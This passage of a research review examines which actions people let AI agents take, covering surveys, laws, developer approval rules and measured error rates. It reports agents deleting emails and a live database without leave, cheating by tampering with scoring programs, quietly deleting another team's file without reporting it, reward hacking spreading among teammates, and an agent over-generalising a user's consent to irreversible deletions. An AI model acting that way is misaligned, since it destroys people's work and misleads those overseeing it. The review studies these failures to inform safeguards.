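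Narrow permissions limit what an agent can delete. GitHub's coding agent, for example, can save work to its own branch but cannot push changes directly to the main branch. Narrow permissions also protect backups, which are useless if the agent can delete them too. One practitioner asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to an entire workspace, and it changed other projects as well. Limiting its access to that project's folder would have prevented this, but the user has to know in advance which folders the task requires.

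A limit works only if something other than the agent enforces it. Yan cites a case in which an agent began deleting a researcher's emails despite an instruction to "confirm before acting". Even with enforcement, some actions can get through. Yan's prototype uses an AI model to sort an agent's tools by what they do, and in a simulation it failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

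None of these studies directly compares how much data approval steps, backups, delays and undo would each save. But the evidence on approvals suggests letting agents delete recoverable files without asking, so that people face fewer requests and can concentrate on deletions that nobody can reverse. Fewer requests would not be enough, since testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Describing each deletion in plain words might help. Presenting all the deletions together in a plan might also help, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests.

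## Do experts draw the line where the public does?

Experts disagree about where to draw the line. For many tasks, AI researchers think agents need less human help than the workers who do those tasks think they need. Doctors and nurses expect to stay responsible for whatever they hand over. Specialists in AI risk worry more about weapons and concentrated power than about everyday delegation. The groups differ partly because each answered a different question.

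### Workers' wishes and AI experts' ratings

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks between January and May 2025, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers rated only computer-based tasks from their own occupation that they had done before. After considering how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do the task for them, assuming it could do it completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks.

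Some of the tasks workers most wanted to hand over involve money or messages. Payroll clerks rated issuing pay adjustments 4.60, and tax preparers rated scheduling appointments with clients 5.00. But ticket agents rated contacting customers about changed travel arrangements only 1.67. Only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media scored above 3. One art director wanted help with tedious workflow but "No content creation".

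The ranking of individual tasks is rough because each task had, on average, about eight ratings at most. Workers also disagreed widely about the same task. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation.

Both groups also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person must contribute:

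- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform best.
- H3: human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5%, and experts chose the higher level for the remaining tasks, about a quarter. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts placed 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, mainly at H1.

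Shao and colleagues interpret the 47.5% as a preference for more human agency than experts consider technologically necessary. The wording of the question makes this less certain. Workers had to say how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a bookkeeper who chose H4 may have wanted control or may have expected the software to fail without her. The experts judged what was feasible with the technology of the time. Neither group was asked what people should allow an agent to do.

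### The widest gaps

Shao and colleagues ranked the gaps by occupation. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups spread their ratings across the five levels in the same way and rises as the ratings diverge. These ten occupations had the widest gaps:

| Occupation | Workers' most common level | Experts' most common level | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distributors and dispatchers | H4 | H3 | 0.83 |
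| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 | 0.68 |
| Sales agents for securities and financial services | H2 | H1 | 0.62 |
| Travel agents | H2 | H1 | 0.57 |
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 | 0.57 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 | 0.57 |
| Transportation planners | H3 | H4 | 0.56 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 | 0.54 |
| Clerks in bookkeeping, accounting and auditing | H2 | H1 | 0.53 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 | 0.53 |

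Three of the ten occupations deal mainly with finance, and in all three the workers saw more need for a human than the experts did. The gap was three levels for financial examiners, who check whether banks and other firms follow the rules. But in public relations, transportation planning and aerospace engineering, the experts wanted more human involvement than the workers did.

The experts knew about AI but not necessarily about bookkeeping or power grids. Nearly half were PhD students. The experts agreed moderately with one another (0.51 for the agency scale, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings of what AI could do correlated only weakly with what workers wanted to hand over (0.17). For 31.6% of tasks, the experts considered AI capable but workers had little desire to delegate.

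### What later work has found

The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 test tasks built from duties that workers in Shao and colleagues' study wanted to delegate. In one, an agent must do a reporter's fact-checking by comparing several years of water-quality data with official guidance. On the harder half of the tasks, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored 21.9%. The best score by May 2026 was 45.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger models have come out since.

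Li and colleagues grouped their checks into chains and gave credit for a chain only if the agent passed every check in it. An agent that reached the right figure by a wrong inference got nothing for that chain, so a score of 45.9% doesn't mean that agents completed only 45.9% of the work. The researchers also made the tasks difficult on purpose, with conflicting source files. Still, the low scores of 2025 models suggest that experts who thought agents could manage alone may have been too optimistic about the harder versions of a job.

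Repeating the 2025 survey now would help explain the gap between workers and experts. If workers now asked for less human involvement, doubts about the technology of 2025 would probably explain much of the gap.

Workers are also more eager to hand over tasks they find pointless. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks on statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and they rated its need for human collaboration 0.22 points lower.

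But a task that bores the person doing it can matter a great deal to someone else. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents were among the tasks with high pointlessness scores. A loan officer may be glad to give an agent her hundredth application of the week, but the applicant's chance of buying a house depends on it. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks may serve important functions, such as compliance and accountability. Knowing a task well doesn't make someone a good judge of the harm a mistake would do to others.

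### What workers want and what developers build

Workers and developers disagree about how AI should behave. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared what 202 workers wanted from AI with what 197 developers intended to design. The workers were probably the same people as in Ghia and colleagues' study. Both groups rated twelve traits, such as whether an AI should be straightforward or polite, for the same 171 tasks.

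Workers and developers differed most over politeness. Workers preferred straightforward systems, while developers preferred polite ones. The difference averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale across the 16 sectors where it was significant. Workers also wanted more tolerant and flexible systems, while developers favoured strict and determined ones. The gap over strictness was widest in community and social service, education and management, where people often have to make exceptions. A teacher who sometimes accepts late coursework might not want an agent that always rejects it. Both groups wanted systems that users could challenge.

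These figures are based on ratings by the AI model GPT-4o, which imitated workers and developers. This let Ranjit and colleagues cover 10,131 tasks. The human ratings alone gave almost the same result for politeness, but some of the smaller differences changed. The developers were mostly software, data and IT staff who used AI regularly, and many may never have built an agent.

The comparison suggests that developers may misjudge what workers want from an agent once they have one, but it doesn't show whether developers and workers would delegate different tasks. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI before workers can consent.

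Agent developers also differ in what worries them most. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an AI engineer in corporate services ranked attacks on an agent's external resources first, while a technical architect in healthcare ranked the effect on human agency first.

### Business leaders and clinicians

Most technology leaders trust agents with some work but not with their core business, according to a survey of more than 600 of them by Harvard Business Review and Workato, reported in *'But is that real work?'* (Kulp, 2025). Workato sells software for connecting business systems and has an interest in the results, because it promotes coordinating specialised agents as a solution to some of the problems the survey identified.

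| Leaders' trust in agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Only for routine operational tasks | 43% |
| For supervised uses or complex processes outside the core business | 39% |
| Fully, for essential processes from start to finish | 6% |
| Not at all for business operations | 8% |

Few of these leaders seem to object to agents in principle, since 86% said their companies planned to invest more in them over the next two years. The obstacles they named most often were security and privacy (31%), output quality (23%) and processes not ready for automation (22%). Better technology and preparation could reduce all three.

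Companies that sell agents recognise some of the same dangers as their users do. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes a report in which Salesforce warns that its AI could send emails that a sales manager "may not have reviewed or approved". The students who used OpenClaw objected to the same thing.

Clinicians know the work they would be delegating and may be held responsible for the results. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026). The interviewees expected agents to reduce routine paperwork and improve the coordination of care, but also to create the new work of monitoring the agents and dealing with exceptions. Mache and colleagues summarise one theme as "delegating action without delegating responsibility".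 A nurse might let an agent arrange a patient's follow-up appointments and still be held responsible if it missed one.

This concern would remain even if agents became very accurate, because the nurse would be blamed less often but would still be answerable for decisions she had not made. The interviewees volunteered and mostly described what they expected, so the study can't show how common the concern is or whether it would last with daily use.

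### Specialists in AI risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to rank the dangers of AI. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 risk specialists rated 24 risks for the next five years. They were not asked which tasks people should withhold from agents.

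The risks experts considered most severe included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes trusting AI with too much, ranked only 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them. The rankings may differ because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could pick their top three from the full list.

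The experts rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors, especially to fraud, security weaknesses and system failures. This is consistent with the public's reluctance to let agents handle money, though the experts were judging an industry and the public a personal account. (The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the results, according to Saeri and colleagues.)

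The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned them at most moderate responsibility for addressing those risks. They placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. On this view, it is not enough to let each person decide which tasks are too risky for an agent.

### The case for a fixed limit

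Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should never build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

They distinguish five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it decides how to use a tool; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. Up to this level, developers determine which functions exist, so they can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent is fully autonomous and can write new functions, which may cause unforeseen security breaches.

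Mitchell and colleagues then considered how greater autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, because a more autonomous agent can do more for its user. But risks to safety, privacy and security also grow, and errors can compound over many steps. They saw no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy that would justify these risks. They also cited a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

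The argument is persuasive for systems that could cause a catastrophe, where even one error may be unacceptable. It is less useful for everyday delegation because the limit depends on who controls the code rather than what the agent does. An agent that empties a bank account through a single approved payment function is not fully autonomous by this definition. Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code, but whether they cross the limit depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. The analysis also relies on examples and earlier literature and does not measure how much the risk rises at each level.

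Medical experts have proposed a limit based on the task. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a tier of "nondelegable" work that physicians must lead, such as high-stakes diagnosis or treatment decisions where errors are hard to detect or may cause irreversible harm. This limit is closer to the public's objections than one based on code. But a task might leave the tier if doctors found a reliable way to check the AI's work.

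### Limits that depend on evidence

The strongest objection to a fixed limit is that it ignores how well an agent performs and what happens when it fails. If an agent makes fewer payment errors than its user and the bank can reverse the agent's errors, forbidding it to pay could leave the user worse off. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should depend on current evidence, operating conditions and the risk people are willing to accept. An agent could gain authority after performing well and lose it if conditions changed. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends letting agents do low-risk tasks automatically and requiring stricter approval as the possible harm to patients increases.

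An evidence-based limit can be as strict as a fixed one. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) sets out the evidence required before agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis receive more autonomy. No agent had formally passed even the first test, so the paper supports only assistive roles for now. Someone who favours a fixed limit might make the same decision today, but would not change it if an agent later passed.

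Accuracy alone is not enough evidence. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also measure whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with changed conditions, recognises when it is likely to fail and avoids severe harm. They run each task several times and calculate the consistency of its outcomes as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average the result over all tasks. Suppose one agent completes every task in 90% of runs, while another always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 0.64 for consistency and the second scores 1. The second agent is easier to use safely, because its user can learn which task to withhold.

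Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average can hide a rare disaster.

Evidence-based limits are also hard to apply when errors are rare. A tester would need about 30,000 test payments in a row without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that an agent makes one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments. This is feasible in a simulated bank if the payments resemble real ones, but the tester might have to start again whenever the developer changed the model. There may never be enough realistic trials for a crisis that happens once a decade.

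Tests also can't show whether the agent is doing what its user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that a permission system should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A good test result also doesn't settle who should answer for a task that a nurse delegates. Reliability is therefore a good basis for limits on errors, but objections about consent and responsibility need a different answer.

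## What do laws and developers already reserve for people?

Very few laws forbid people from delegating an act to a machine. More often, laws require that a person be able to oversee an AI system or review its decisions. Most of these rules protect people from decisions that organisations make about them, and they rarely cover what someone's own agent may pay, send or delete. Official guidance and developers' approval steps cover some of these actions, but the guidance is voluntary and developers can change their products at any time.

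### Decisions a machine may not make alone

The best-known commitments concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises that no court can enforce. The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself, so AI could still analyse the warnings a president acts on.

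The EU's AI Act is less strict about courts than the public would probably like. According to its preamble, judges' final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides how courts read a law and creates no duty of its own. The binding articles classify AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk but don't ban it. National constitutions and the right to a fair trial may still require a human judge.

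Illinois has a firmer rule for therapy. An August 2025 law bars licensed therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. Therapists must review and approve any treatment plan AI produces, but may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The law is close to what Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted, since most accepted some help from AI with emotional distress but few wanted it to take over.

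Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers far more decisions. It gives people a right not to face a fully automated decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way (text reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). The Irish Data Protection Commission's summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

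*Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, treats the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The word "right" in the article might otherwise suggest that people must object before the rule protects them.

An organisation can't satisfy Article 22 by adding a person who has no real say. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

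The European Commission proposed loosening this rule in November 2025. At present, a company that claims it had to automate a decision to fulfil a contract may lose if a person could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that possibility alone would no longer defeat the claim. According to Turki, a study for the European Trade Union Institute concludes that Uber would have had a stronger case under the new wording. The institute represents workers' interests, but this conclusion follows fairly directly from the change.

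The proposal may not become law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, because the text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but the European Parliament was still discussing the proposal in November. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

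### Britain's right to challenge a decision

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

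The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions about people. An organisation must tell the people affected about the decisions and let them put their case, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan without first showing that one of the EU's three exceptions applies. After the refusal, the applicant can ask for a person to review the case.

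These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so much depends on what "meaningful" means. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making, sets a demanding standard. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand how the system works and where it fails
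- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. A bank employee who approved loan refusals by default, as some software practitioners do with permission requests, would not count as meaningfully involved.

The ICO also distinguishes between making a decision and applying a rule that a person has already set. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept, software that rejects other cards isn't making a decision. By the same logic, an agent that a landlord tells to reject applicants who want a shorter lease is applying the landlord's rule. If the landlord told it to reject unreliable applicants instead, it would have to judge each person, and the safeguards would probably apply.

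### Human oversight from December 2027

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems, a person must be able to step in but doesn't have to approve each action. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

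The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, puts the delay at 16 months and notes that the human oversight obligations have not changed.

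Even then, the duty will not cover most everyday delegation, such as having an agent book a flight. It applies to high-risk systems, which will usually include agents that screen job applicants for an employer.

The same amendment added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, dates both bans to 2 December 2026. Lawmakers want nobody to produce such material, so these bans do not reserve the work for people.

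### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Disclosure rules do not restrict what an agent does. Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure when people interact with AI since 2 August 2026, and Mills confirms that the amendment did not postpone it. An agent that negotiates with a landlord by email probably has to identify itself as AI. Article 50 was written for systems that deal with people directly, so it probably does not cover a condolence note that AI drafts and a person sends.

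Disclosure could satisfy people who consider automatic replies dishonest, but not those who find them unnatural. It can also hurt senders, since Khadpe and colleagues found that an AI label made the writer of an apology seem less warm.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has the most specific official advice on everyday actions. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval. It suggests approval for irreversible actions, such as "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments", and for high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.

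The framework is less strict than this list implies. Elsewhere it describes an agent that asks for approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment "above a predefined amount". It also suggests letting users set their own thresholds for purchases. This fits the polls in which more people would let an agent spend small sums than large ones.

One of the framework's case studies comes from Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Hardware outside the agent's control then blocks anything beyond those limits. A person therefore approves the month's payments in advance rather than one by one. A wrong payment below the ceiling could still get through.

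IMDA acknowledges that people cannot continuously watch every agent, and in May 2026 it expanded the framework's advice on keeping approvals effective. It says organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast answers may mean nobody is reading the requests. It also says an agent should not act if no reviewer is available.

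Security agencies give similar advice in less detail. Agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

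Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) focuses on agents that businesses use with their customers. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) includes processing refunds among the possible uses, so the CMA accepts that a company's agent may send money. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* lists clear disclosure, training, testing and monitoring among the CMA's expectations. The CMA also expects "regular human oversight", according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). This means checking that the agent gives correct results and complies with the law, which a company can do without approving every refund.

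All this advice is for organisations. An individual who connects an agent to their inbox gets little help from it, unless the developer has built the recommended approval steps into the product.

### What developers block and what they ask about

Developers' limits affect private users more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs when they introduced agents that operate websites (ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and Claude for Chrome in August 2025). Google described its limits for Gemini in Chrome in December 2025. The table compares the rules as first announced.

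| Action | ChatGPT agent | Claude for Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first or leaves the step to the user |
| Bank transfer | Refuses | Cannot open financial services sites | Asks before opening a banking site and before paying |
| Sending a message | Requires the user to watch | Asks before publishing or sharing personal data | Asks first or leaves the step to the user |
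| Deletion | No specific rule announced | No specific rule announced | No specific rule, but asks before other consequential actions |

All three companies let agents make purchases with the user's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic were stricter about bank transfers, perhaps because a transfer can empty an account and is often harder to reverse than a card payment. ChatGPT agent would not make a transfer even if an ordinary user approved it. Anthropic offered an experimental mode with fewer interruptions, but it kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

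Deletion received the least attention in these announcements, though IMDA groups it with payments and messages. One reason may be that these agents work in a browser, where people shop and write more often than they delete files.

Coding agents can delete far more, and some now need less human approval than they did in 2025. Claude Code's switch to auto mode is the clearest example.

Google's coding agent for Android developers still asks before doing something its user has not approved. According to Android Developers' *Manage agent permissions*, the user can choose "Allow" for a single task or "Always allow" for repeated work. Permission to write files also authorises all related tools, and the agent runs some common commands without asking if the user has given it access to read the files. The user sees fewer requests but may grant more than she realises. She can check the permissions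 later in the settings, and an optional sandbox limits what the agent can change without explicit consent.

In the case study that IMDA published, permission for Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, to edit files lasts for only one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a command resembles one the user has approved but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can ask again. It also explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects.

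### What the rules protect

Approval steps for payments and deletions mainly protect people from losses, so the case for them weakens as agents become more reliable. Other rules serve purposes that greater reliability would not meet. Helbing's commentary ties Article 22 to human dignity because the article protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". A very accurate system could still treat a loan applicant that way. Courts keep human judges partly for legitimacy, since the people a court punishes can expect someone to answer for the judgment.

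Some limits also protect whoever builds or deploys the agent. IMDA lists "actions that may trigger liability" among those that may need approval, which concerns the organisation's own legal risk. A developer that refuses to let its agent make bank transfers protects users from some thefts and also avoids some complaints, and it is hard to tell from the refusal which mattered more to the developer.

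The strongest rules partly match what the public most firmly refuses to delegate. People overwhelmingly reject AI that launches weapons or sentences criminals, and governments have made commitments or written rules about both. However, the nuclear commitments are not enforceable, and the AI Act does not require a human judge. Illinois reserves therapy for people, but none of the rules described here does the same for childcare or religious ministry, which Friis and Riley's participants also wanted to keep from machines.

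Everyday actions are mostly unregulated, though payments are a partial exception. EU payment law generally requires the payer to confirm an online payment with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, but banks may exempt small payments and regular ones to the same recipient. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities. A woman who tells her agent to answer her friends' messages and delete her old photos would usually break none of these rules. Whether the agent asks her first depends on the product and her settings.

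## Do people's refusals match the actual risk?

People's refusals only partly match the risk. People seem too cautious about letting agents make small, refundable purchases and too relaxed about letting them delete files that have no backup. They are probably right not to let agents make large transfers or send emails that the user hasn't read. These conclusions are tentative because researchers know much more about how agents behave in tests than about how often they go wrong in ordinary use.

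### Expected unrecovered loss

To compare such different actions, one can estimate the average loss that remains each time an agent acts:

L = p × m × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance that the agent takes a wrong action, m is the cost of the mistake, and r is the share of that cost the user recovers. All figures in this table are invented.

| Action | p | m | r | L | Saved by a check that catches 60% of errors |
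|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy something for $200 by card | 2% | $200 | 0.9 | $0.40 | $0.24 |
| Transfer $2,000 from a bank account | 0.5% | $2,000 | 0.1 | $9.00 | $5.40 |
| Send an email that would cost $300 if it misfired | 3% | $300 | 0 | $9.00 | $5.40 |
| Delete files, risking $5,000 of work with a backup | 0.5% | $5,000 | 0.95 | $1.25 | $0.75 |
| Delete files, risking $5,000 of work without a backup | 0.5% | $5,000 | 0 | $25.00 | $15.00 |

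The purchase goes wrong four times as often as the transfer, but its average loss is far smaller because the user gets most of the money back. The email's average loss is as large as the transfer's, although much less is at stake, because nobody can unsend an email.

An approval step is worthwhile when the share of errors it catches, multiplied by L, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes a minute, which the user values at 50 cents. If it catches 60% of errors, roughly the share of unrequested actions that people stopped in Yan's study, it is worthwhile for everything in the table except the purchase. If it catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is also not worthwhile for the deletion with a backup, where it saves only 17 cents. The backup saves $23.75 per deletion, more than either check.

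An average loss of $9 per transfer can mean that 199 transfers in 200 go well and one costs the user $1,800. Someone with $2,000 in savings may sensibly refuse a risk that a richer person would take. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar argument by researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They think it is rational for users to delegate only low-risk tasks as long as users cannot limit their possible losses.

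### How often agents take a wrong action

Some of the best evidence on p comes from simulations of real accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 public reports of agent incidents and rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. Nearly every simulation has a control version designed to remove only the cause given in the report. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database used for both development and the public site. In the simulation, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the usual tests to check the fix wipes the live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database.

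Agents built on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, and caused it in at most 1% of control sessions. The rate was 17% to 21% when the original mistake was a wrong target, such as the wrong folder, recipient or amount, and 29% to 44% when the agent could take a high-impact action without the limit or confirmation that a human process would require.

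These percentages are much higher than p would be in ordinary use, because every simulation contains a trap that has already caught an agent. If one deletion task in 100 contained such a trap and the agent fell into a quarter of those traps, they would add only 0.25 percentage points to p. Nobody seems to have measured how many everyday tasks contain one.

Commercial coding agents did fairly well at avoiding destructive actions. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code through ten simulations with approval requests turned off. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same simulation, where it copied files from Apple's iCloud and deleted the originals without noticing that it had copied only empty placeholders. In the Replit simulation, both agents asked for permission before doing anything dangerous.

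There is less evidence on payments. One simulation recreates a case in which an agent gave away about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. None of the five current models repeated that mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, did. The simulations of messaging mostly test whether an attacker can trick an agent into disclosing private data. In twelve simulations of known attacks on commercial products, the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. These simulations don't measure how often an agent emails the wrong colleague or buys shoes in the wrong size.

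Agents are also poor at recognising when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or query the other, for instance because the instructions conflict. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether they could rebook it, which left the user with no flight. The ability to stop was largely unrelated to the ability to complete tasks, so an agent that gets more done is not necessarily safer. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

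A failed test does not always mean a loss. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with people, an agent fails the safety check if it makes a payment without asking first, even if the payment is correct. This check suits someone who wants to approve every payment, but its failure rate would overstate p for someone who only cares where the money goes.

### Why the choice of agent matters

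Risk depends on the agent as well as the task. The safety-testing company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

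In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A person deciding whether to let AI tidy a shared folder would therefore need to know which model was doing the work. Most surveys that ask people whether they would delegate tasks to AI don't name a model.

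Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes work. That is plausible, but a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee a low p, because an agent can be honest and still careless. Wang and colleagues examined 164 sessions in which agents built on two of their models caused harm. No agent named the hazard before acting, although in 64 sessions the agent had already read something that revealed it.

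In the study by Wang and colleagues, differences between simulations explained 75% of the variance in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. Their five models had fairly similar overall rates of harm, whereas Gray Swan's 20 models ranged from almost never cheating to cheating most of the time. Models may also differ more in their willingness to take forbidden shortcuts than in their ability to notice an ordinary hazard.

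An agent can become riskier as it works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with teams of agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An agent's memory can also make it riskier. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent not to ask before deleting one small file. The agent saved a note that the user preferred action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions".

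### What people lost and what they recovered

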